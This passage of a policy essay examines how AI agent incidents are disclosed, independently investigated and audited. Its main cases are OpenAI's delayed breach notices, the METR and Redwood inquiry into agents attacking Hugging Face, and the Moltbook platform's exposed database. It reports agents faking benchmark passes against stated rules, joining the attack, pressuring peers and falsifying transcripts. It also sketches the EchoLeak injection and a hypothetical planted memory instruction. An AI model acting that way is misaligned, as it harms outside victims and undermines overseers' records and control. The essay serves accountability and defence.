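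Disclosure went much worse in the Australian case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, the company told the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a public mailbox. The breach was public by 13 October, when a Singaporean minister said that his government and others had asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately.

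Based on those dates, OpenAI notified Australia between 72 and 101 days after the breach, and between 10 and 40 days after identifying it. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. This helps explain why OpenAI found the breach late, but not why it then took until September to e-mail Australia. Lehane accepted that the company should have been much faster.

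The choice of a public mailbox is odd as well. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets out how the company tells others about flaws it finds in their software. Under the policy, OpenAI prefers to use dedicated security addresses or private reporting tools, and a manager coordinates the disclosures and keeps records. The policy does not cover intrusions by OpenAI's own agents, but an organisation whose files an agent has already opened needs at least as much care.

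OpenAI has since promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore immediately once it is confident that an incident has occurred. It has not committed to a deadline, and Lehane said it was waiting to see whether the government would set one. Under this promise, the company decides when it is confident. Lehane defended the company by saying that some governments want a deep analysis first while others want to hear at once. A short early notice with details to follow, which Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents, could satisfy both.

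The dates in an Anthropic case are less precise. UA.News reports that one of the company's test models filed a visa application through a public form on the US State Department's website in May, and 19 more in August. Anthropic informed the department, which processed none of the applications and found that its systems were intact. The company also published a report on several incidents without naming the systems involved. OpenAI similarly lets affected organisations decide whether to be named in its review of old records. Withholding names is considerate towards the victims, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether two anonymous accounts describe the same event, or to check a company's version with the affected organisation.

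### Confidentiality and accountability

One worry about confidential reporting is that it lets companies satisfy their peers while the public learns nothing. Some evidence from data breaches supports this. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. Companies seem to behave better when someone with power over them will find out.

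Defenders of confidentiality usually argue that people would stop reporting without it. The evidence for this is fairly good for individual workers. Fear of being identified and punished is one of the main reasons they stay silent, and it persists even in anonymous systems. The argument is more inferential for companies. Brundage and colleagues, in a 2020 report quoted by Stein-Perlman and colleagues, explain why it is plausible that companies would hold back, since a company that shares an incident bears the embarrassment while others benefit. But most of the railway companies did not take part even though they had confidentiality.

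Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, points to another difference from aviation. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot reports it, so the pilot has good reason to file first and claim the waiver. Often nobody outside an AI company can see what its agents did. Staying silent is therefore safer for the company, and immunity is worth less because the company was unlikely to face a penalty anyway. If he is right, a confidential channel needs to be backed by measures that make concealment risky, such as inspections, protected whistleblowers or a legal duty to keep logs. Flores also expects lawmakers to resist offering immunity to AI companies after a summer of escapes.

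It helps to have separate reporting systems for learning and accountability. Wei and Heim found that systems combining the two are rare because the goals require conflicting designs, and they suggest separate channels, as aviation has. Shrishak (2023), whom Stein-Perlman and colleagues also quote, proposes such a separate channel for AI near misses, with voluntary and confidential reports, limited immunity from fines, simple forms and a trusted third party in place of a regulator.

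Confidential reporting seems reasonable for near misses that stayed inside a company, because the public loses little by not knowing which company it was, as long as it learns the lesson. The argument is much weaker once an agent has entered someone else's system, because the owner needs to know in order to fix the vulnerability and replace stolen credentials. The company's wish for privacy should not delay notice to the owner, even if the detailed report stays confidential.

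Accascina's rule is "reports confidential, lessons public". He would allow exceptions that are narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not have the final say on publication. NASA's system works similarly, with a database and bulletins that any pilot can read. SAFE's exception for "legal" constraints would need similar limits, or a company could put off meeting the 30-day deadline for as long as a lawsuit remained possible.

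## Independent investigation after an incident

A disclosure, whether confidential or public, is usually the company's own account of its failure. To check that account, someone else has to examine the evidence. The value of the check depends on who sets the questions, who controls the evidence and who decides what to publish.

Companies usually begin with a post-mortem, a written account by the people who run or secure the system. OpenAI's technical report on the July attack is an example. These people know the system and can start immediately, but they are describing their employer's mistakes and sometimes their own.

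Internal auditors work for the company, but they do not run the systems they examine, and they report to the board or one of its committees instead of the managers responsible. They can read training data and confidential designs without negotiating for access. If a near miss never becomes public, they may be the only people outside the team who can check whether staff closed the matter too early. A board committee, such as the one overseeing OpenAI's repairs, usually relies on what managers tell it, whereas an auditor would test the repairs. However, the public seldom sees internal audit findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board acted on them.

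A company negotiates the terms of an outside review with the reviewers, whereas a statutory investigator gets its powers from legislation. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can subpoena records and witnesses. By law, the agency's reports also cannot be used in civil lawsuits for damages, so airlines and manufacturers have less reason to treat an investigation as preparation for a trial.

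| | Who sets the scope | Who controls the evidence | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company post-mortem | Management | The company | The company |
| Internal audit | The auditors, usually with the board's approval | The company, but auditors have a standing right to see it | The board, which rarely publishes |
| Contracted outside review | An agreement between the company and the reviewers | The company, which hands over what it agreed to | The reviewers, subject to any right of the company to redact |
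| Statutory investigator | The investigator, within its legal mandate | The investigator can compel access | The investigator |

### METR's proposal

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed a standard for investigating serious misbehaviour by agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would start with the behaviour itself, establishing which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether any agents tried to deceive people or colluded with one another, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

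The investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. They would also ask whether the behaviour appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned fix would address its cause.

To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. For the deepest investigations, it suggests ablations, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

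Running the model helps because a transcript can support more than one diagnosis. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool. When the tool was corrupted, the model broke the rule, which looked like deliberate deception. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make a weaker model better at mathematics in general. It often copied answers from the practice problems into the prompt, but stopped when the harness made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

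The post attributes the copying to poor judgement. That is plausible, although a model might also stop because the reminder suggested that someone was checking. An investigator needs to be able to run the model again to test these explanations, because with only the original transcript they would have to choose between them by argument.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

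### The METR and Redwood inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an inquiry of the narrower kind. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. The agreement set seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or intend to release them?
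- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What were their key actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
- Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. The others closely resemble questions in METR's proposal.

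OpenAI invited the team for two days, then asked them back twice, in early and mid-August, to address gaps the team had found. The visits totaled six days. During the first two, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were a poor basis for general claims, because the search would tend to miss agents that had used the shared message board without joining the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts (some already in the first set), chosen because the agents had interacted with the board.

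The investigators also had a copy of the board's contents, from which they recovered about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check whether the transcripts the company had handed over were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. METR concluded from this that agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A reviewer who accepts a company's documents without such a check cannot offer the same assurance that they are complete.

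The extra days changed the findings. The team had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had organised much of the work. If the inquiry had ended after the two days first planned, its account of how the agents organised themselves could have been badly wrong.

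### What the agents did

The investigators attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be solved that way. The instructions made clear that only the intended method counted, so the agents were breaking a stated rule when they looked for ways to fake a pass.

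About 1,200 agents used the board. One of them, which had a much larger computing budget than the agent that started the board, took over that agent's notes and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Nine of the 30 agents the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it.

Agents also persuaded others to fail their own tasks so the group could learn something. They looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run experiments they could not recover from. One agent received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay until a third pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others.

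When the attack on Hugging Face accelerated, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. METR found that they joined because they expected the attack to help the shared effort and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A developer that tests agents one at a time could easily miss this behaviour, which depended on having peers to help.

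The coordination was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. METR warns that its analysis may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

### Altered transcripts

Some of the agents interfered with the record the investigators were using. They believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to disguise what they had done. Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, and at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering.

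In every case the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was about deceiving the scoring program, not human readers. The program didn't check transcripts, so the tampering was unnecessary, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already worked out. They also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, so the investigators could learn a lot about their motives.

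The falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but a good falsification would be harder to find, and METR does not rule out having missed some. Most transcripts also had small gaps, partly because the agents' virtual machines had sometimes restarted. An investigator therefore needs to compare the transcript with a record that the agent could not have changed.

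### One of the suspects read the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, looking for patterns and picking out passages for people to check. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to verify fully.

Sol made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. More seriously, Sol had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

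Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treats the episode as a test of whether people will be able to use AI against a rogue AI, and concludes that the idea fell short. The inquiry supports a more limited conclusion, since nobody was using Sol to stop an attack. Sol read the evidence unreliably, but METR also judges that an inquiry of this kind would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI help.

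A second model from another developer might have caught some of Sol's errors, and its developer would have had no part in the incident. OpenAI would understandably hesitate to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem, and Hugging Face had already used an open-weight model to analyse its side of the attack.

### What the agreement left out

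OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the material came from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as Redwood Research also notes in its shorter account. So were:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
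- the full extent of the security compromise
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs

The investigators could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack, so they could not reproduce its behaviour. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. METR's proposal treats the ability to reproduce the behaviour as a basic requirement.

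The limits matter most for determining the cause. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers on the board. If so, part of the fix is to change that training, because removing impossible tasks from the benchmark would leave the tendency in place. Checking this explanation would have required examining the training, which was out of scope.

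The investigation also did not fully explain the end of the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but did not establish what the process was or why it ran. OpenAI's controls would appear to have worked much better if somebody at the company stopped the agents on purpose than if they happened to hit a routine shutdown.

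OpenAI's own report, published the same day as METR's, also describes signals from before the attack. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI drew on METR's findings when writing it, so where the two reports agree, the teams may not have reached their conclusions independently.

### Independence on the company's terms

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

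In return, the team could open its report with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of the removal. The team stated that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Such a statement makes it harder for a company to quietly cut a damaging finding, but readers still have to trust the investigators' view of what was important.

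Critics have objected that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation after imposing very restrictive terms on it. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, who was close to the inquiry, told the New York Times that it had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considers the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company is fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse, noting that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

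OpenAI replied that the collaboration sets an important precedent and that it will use what it learned to support future investigations better. The investigators defended the arrangement, writing that OpenAI had been forthcoming, had supplied more data when they asked, and had let them in while its own work was still under way. METR depends on good relations with companies, and its investigators acknowledge that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

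The criticism of the inquiry's scope is right, but the inquiry produced findings that OpenAI had little reason to want. It contradicted the company's first explanation of why the agents attacked and reported that agents had falsified records. Its conclusions about what the agents did seem fairly reliable, given the check on completeness. It provides almost no independent evidence on whether OpenAI responded well or has fixed the problem, so the company should not get credit for an independent review of either.

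Companies may voluntarily give outside investigators deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to host "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside the companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic would give them access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and speak to staff. That access could fill the largest gap in the August inquiry. But Anthropic will pay for the work, and its first choice, the consultancy Accenture, already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Meanwhile, METR is investigating Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests.

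### Proposals for a public investigator

No American body can yet investigate incidents involving AI agents the way the transportation board investigates aircraft accidents. The nearest precedent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order. It had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate. Its 2024 review of a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts still concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach, and criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the likely cause uncorrected for months. An outside body that keeps asking questions can evidently improve on a company's own post-mortem, at least when the company depends on government business.

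The Board's legal basis was weak. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the Board in statute, but Congress did not pass the bill. In January 2025, DHS dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including everyone on the Board. The Board was then reviewing a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies.

On 18 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell (Republican) and Ritchie Torres (Democrat) introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The board would sit within CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. It would need a majority vote to open an investigation. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to publish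 its criteria for selecting incidents and would face regular congressional oversight.

The board could not regulate or enforce anything, but that would not necessarily make it weak, since the transportation board cannot write rules or impose fines either. Its access to evidence would matter more. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill includes rules on access to information, but neither account mentions a subpoena power. If the board has none, a company could again decide how much investigators see.

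The two accounts also describe the bill's protection against liability differently. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, whereas ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face liability based on its findings. The difference matters to a company deciding how freely to talk, because a claimant's lawyer could still use the findings of a board that assigns no liability, unless the law bars them from court.

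The board's position inside CISA is another weakness, because CISA helped write the October guidance on control incidents and the board would find it awkward to conclude that the guidance had failed. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict.

Senator Edward Markey's bill of September 2026 is closer to the aviation model. It would create an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, with five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have to publish its findings. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that it would also examine near misses and failures of government oversight, and run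 a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The board would concentrate on federal civilian systems and critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether it would investigate a break-in at a company like Hugging Face.

Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and seem eager to investigate technology companies. That may make a board with subpoena power more likely, though states may move faster than Congress, according to the same roundup.

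Illinois has already passed a law, SB 315, but it requires annual audits of whether developers comply with their obligations, not investigations after incidents. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would similarly require large frontier developers to retain a licensed outside organisation to audit their compliance with its transparency requirements, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

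An auditor of this kind could confirm that a company has published its safety framework and filed its reports without asking why 700 agents joined an attack. One advantage of annual audits over investigations is that they happen even if nobody outside the company has noticed a failure. If auditors also sampled a company's internal alerts and checked how staff had resolved them, they could find near misses that would never reach an investigations board. The law or the audit contract would have to give them access to those records.

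## What an audit of a networked agent platform would examine

Auditors with full access to a company still have to know which records to ask for. This is hardest on a networked agent platform, a service on which agents run by many owners exchange messages, tools or instructions. The model developers, the agents' owners and the platform's operator each hold only part of the record. The reporting laws also put few duties on the operator, so it may never have considered which records to keep.

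Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026, is a useful test case. Agents post, comment and vote there, and earn a reputation score called karma. Many of them ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, soon noted that the agents were "self-organizing" and even discussing how to speak privately. Finding out whether they were doing this on their own would have required an audit, which the site's poor security would have made very difficult.

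### Moltbook's open database

*Hacking Moltbook* explains how the security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database at the end of January. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service. Websites that use Supabase often include a public key in their code, where any visitor can find it. This is safe as long as the database has rules limiting which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone who copied the key could read and alter its entire production database without logging in.

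Wiz found about 4.75 million exposed records. They included:

- access keys for 1.5 million registered agents, each sufficient to take over an account
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for other services, including OpenAI's

The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how many agents a person could register, and it had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI system, so a person could post as one by sending the site a simple web request. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", a line that Fortune (2026) and others repeated.

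The database shows that a small number of people registered a large number of accounts. It is weaker evidence about who wrote the posts, since an owner with 88 agents might have let all of them post freely. The average of 88 agents per owner also may not describe a typical owner. If one person had registered 500,000 accounts with a script, everyone else would have averaged about 59.

Moltbook responded quickly. Wiz first contacted its maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the flaw 18 minutes later. By 23:29 Moltbook had closed the tables that held the agents' keys and the owners' details. It secured the private messages at 00:13. Wiz then found that it could still change posts, and edited one to prove it. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44 and closed the last exposed tables at 01:00, a little over three hours after the first contact. It later deleted the edited post and thanked Wiz.

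This was good incident response, but it did not establish whether anyone else had used the database first. A second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw. Since at least two outsiders found it within days of the launch, an auditor could not rule out that someone with worse intentions had found it too.

### System, contextual and cognitive causes

Auditors need some idea of an incident's possible causes before they can decide which records matter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that accident investigators use to study human error, and divides the causes of agent incidents into three classes.

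System factors are present wherever the agent is used and include its training data and feedback, the training method, the developer's standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors depend on the particular use, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding something, making a poor decision or carrying out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

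System and contextual factors help to produce the cognitive error that comes last in the chain. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, involved all three. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions (context), the harness did not filter them out (system), and the model treated them as commands or failed to recognise them as malicious (cognitive error). Each cause suggests a different repair. Ezell and colleagues could identify these factors from public advisories, but they could not determine why the model complied. To determine that, an investigator would need the email, the prompts the harness built from it, the model's reasoning and a record of what Microsoft's fix changed.

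They recommend keeping activity logs, documentation of the system and changes to it, and information about the agent's tools. Some records help identify only one class of cause. For example, a web page the agent read is evidence about context, while the model's reasoning and actions can be evidence about all three classes. But the written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and developers who penalise bad intentions in the reasoning can teach the model to hide them.

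The framework is a good guide to what might have gone wrong, but nobody has shown that two investigators using it would reach the same diagnosis. Its one full case study relies on public information, and the framework works best for a single agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to extend it to attacks on agents. The extended version would also record what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, who delegated each task to whom, which components trust one another, and all messages between agents.

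Those additions matter a lot on a shared platform, where agents that each work as designed can still cause an incident when they interact. The list is based on expert judgement, not a trial on real incidents, and Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to document failures that arise when agents interact.

### From evidence to restart

An audit could proceed in nine steps, some of which would overlap. An urgent warning to a victim should not wait for the steps listed before it.

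| Step | Records needed | Who usually holds them | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Logs, memory, software and model versions as they were | Everyone involved | Clean-up and routine deletion destroy the evidence |
| Identify agents and owners | Registrations, models, verified owners | Operator, owners | One person's accounts look like a crowd |
| Map messages | Sender, recipient, time and full text | Operator | Coordination looks like coincidence, or the reverse |
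| List permissions and credentials | What each agent could reach and what it used | Owners, outside services | A break-in looks like permitted use |
| Trace instructions | Prompts, add-ons, memory changes, earlier versions of posts | Owners, authors of add-ons, operator | The last agent in the chain gets all the blame |
| Test causes by replay | Exact model, settings and recorded inputs | Model developer, owners | Explanations remain guesses |
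| Find affected outsiders | Outgoing connections, logs of the systems contacted | Operator, outside services | Victims keep using stolen credentials |
| Review the operator's decisions | Alerts, approvals, risk assessments | Operator | Staff fix the fault but not the decision behind it |
| Verify the remedy | Tests of the repaired system | Operator | The restart repeats the incident |

### Preserving evidence

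According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies' October 2026 guidance advises organisations to preserve the model's weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the environment in which the agent ran and its network logs, to the extent an investigation needs them. They should also keep the actions and tool calls that a control rejected. Rejected actions are easy to discard because nothing happened, but they may be the only evidence of what an agent attempted in a near miss.

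The agencies want organisations to monitor the model, the harness, the computer running the harness and the network, so that the records from each can be checked against the others. If an agent's transcript leaves out a connection to an outside server, the network log should still contain it. This works only if agents cannot reach the logs. OpenAI's agents altered some of their own transcripts in July, so the agencies' advice to make logs tamper-resistant and keep them away from agents addresses a known problem.

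An agent's context (all the text available to the model at a given moment) may contain a malicious instruction that is gone a few steps later, so Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the full context in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. A version number may be enough for outside data and memory, but the operator needs a full copy of any memory the agent can write to.

A large log can still be of little use. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), logs fail in real incidents because they arrive late, lack details, have unreliable timestamps or have been reduced to summaries. Timestamps are a particular problem when agents run on many computers. If two machines' clocks differ by three seconds, an answer can appear before its question in the combined record, and an auditor could mistake the agent that followed a suggestion for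 the one that made it.

Auditors need to do much of this work before logs are routinely deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI did not identify the June 2026 intrusion into an Australian government portal until August, when a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months where its logging rules apply. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may still be too short to catch an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory. The Act also does not specify which details of tool calls, memory changes or delegation to record.

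An auditor should therefore begin by asking every party to suspend deletion. On Moltbook, those parties would have included Supabase, the companies whose models the agents used, and the owners of any agents under suspicion. Copying the database and its access logs before each repair would also have helped, but would not have justified leaving the database open for hours. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, which protected users' privacy but meant its copy could not be used as evidence later.

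### Identifying agents and owners

An auditor needs to know which accounts exist, who controls each one, and which model and harness it uses. Moltbook's database linked agents to owners, which is how Wiz discovered that a small number of people controlled a large number of accounts. Without that link, 88 accounts upvoting the same post would look like broad agreement even if one person controlled them all.

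Moltbook's records were less useful for reaching those people. LexisNexis' *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole*, an early news report, said that just over 6,000 owners had their email addresses exposed. Wiz later counted 35,000 exposed addresses, but 29,631 of them came from people who had signed up for early access to another Moltbook product. The two figures are consistent if only about a third of the 17,000 owners had an email address on record. For the rest, an auditor might have had little more than an X account name, which is weak evidence of identity.

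A platform may not know which model an agent uses, since the owner can switch models without telling it. Auditors need the exact version because a flaw in one model could affect thousands of agents whose owners have no other connection. The owner's harness or the model developer's records should show which version the agent used. A harness may also create temporary sub-agents to handle parts of a task, so Pustozerova and colleagues would record the agents that ran as well as those in the original design.

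### Who wrote a post

Once the agents are identified, an auditor can map which agents sent messages to which others. The operator is usually the best source because it handles messages between agents whose owners have never met. The map should include private messages and cover unintended channels as well as official ones. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to restrict agents to intended channels where possible, which would make the map much easier to complete.

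The map also depends on knowing who really sent each message, which the open database made uncertain on Moltbook. Okta's *Agents run amok* explains that the site gave each agent a key at registration, and anyone with the key could post as that agent. Even if nobody tampered with the database, a post under an agent's name therefore proves only that somebody had its key.

Suppose a plan for agents to develop a secret language had appeared under a popular agent's name. The agent might have written it unprompted or because its owner told it to. The owner might have written it by hand, or a stranger might have posted it with a copied key. Someone could also have rewritten a harmless post directly in the database, as Wiz did in its test. Such edits remained possible for 75 minutes after Moltbook closed the table of keys. Closing the table did not disable keys already copied, so an auditor would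 also need to know when Moltbook replaced them.

To help determine who or what wrote a post, an auditor could compare three records. The owner's harness should have a transcript of the agent writing the post. The company that runs the model may have a log of the same output. The platform's web server should have a record of the request that delivered the post, including the sender's network address. If all three match, the agent almost certainly produced the text, and the prompts in the transcript should show whether the owner asked for it. If the transcript is complete but does not contain the post, a person or another program probably used the agent's key.

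The receiving system's log is especially valuable because the agent did not write it. An agent can claim that it sent a message or left a server untouched, but the server's log records the requests that reached it. A receiver can be compromised too. Moltbook's table of posts was open to anyone, so it was poor evidence of what the posts had originally contained. Access logs that Supabase held separately would have been better evidence, if they recorded direct changes to the database.

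Raw logs often need interpretation as well. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a click on part of a page but not that the click approved something. On an agent platform, a record that one account sent 400 characters to another is of little use unless the auditor can also see that the message asked for a password. Auditors should keep the raw event alongside their interpretation, because the interpretation may be wrong.

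### Permissions and credentials

An auditor should compare what each agent was allowed to do with what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues cite a study of Android phones in which apps often requested more permissions than they used. Broad access that an agent never used is a hazard. If an agent used access that nobody had given it, it has probably broken in somewhere or obtained another user's credentials.

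An audit would also compare the autonomy an agent was designed to have with the autonomy it has in practice. The design may require a person to approve every change, but the agent may actually have permission to act for hours without anyone watching. Approval records can show how much supervision took place, but they are not conclusive, since someone who approves 300 requests in ten minutes has barely reviewed them.

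Delegation makes permissions harder to interpret. Suppose Alice's agent asks Bob's agent for a file, and Bob's agent downloads it using Bob's credentials. The storage company's log will show an ordinary download by Bob. Only the request between the agents shows that Alice's agent started it, and Alice may not have known about it. An auditor therefore needs to trace the task back to whoever first asked for it and record which identity each agent used at each step.

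On Moltbook, the damage could have spread beyond the site. Some agents had shared OpenAI keys in private messages, apparently on the assumption that nobody else could read the messages. Anyone who found a working key could have run OpenAI's models at the owner's expense. Moltbook's logs would not have shown that use, but OpenAI's usage records might have. The OpenAI keys would also have kept working even if Moltbook had replaced every key it had issued.

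ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop NIST held on 14 May 2026 were concerned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and services. Responders may have to withdraw the agent's credentials from each service, which requires a complete list of those services.

### Following an instruction through skills and memory

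An agent can receive instructions from its developer, its owner, other agents and anything it reads. It may also load a skill, which is a shared package of instructions, sometimes with code, that adds an ability such as managing a calendar. An instruction that contributed to an incident may have arrived long before it.

Someone with write access to Moltbook could have edited a popular post to include a hidden instruction, telling any agent that read it to save a note to itself. The note might tell the agent to send a copy of its files to a certain address the next time its owner asked for a backup. Moltbook could then restore the original post, and nothing on the site would look wrong. If an owner asked for a backup two months later, that day's transcript would show the agent following a note in its own memory. An investigator with no earlier records might conclude that the agent had decided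 to steal the files.

To find the real source, the investigator would need the edited version of the post, evidence that the agent had read it, and a record of when the note entered its memory. The logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend would capture some of this, but the record of memory changes that Pustozerova and colleagues add would most directly connect the two dates. Wiz showed that such an edit was possible, but its report contains no evidence that anyone made one.

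Skills also need version records. If a skill's author publishes a harmful update and withdraws it a day later, the current copy will look harmless. An investigator who knows which version each agent loaded can compare agents that had the harmful one with agents that did not. Agents that loaded it and still behaved properly are worth examining too, because their settings or model may have protected them.

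### Why replay is unreliable

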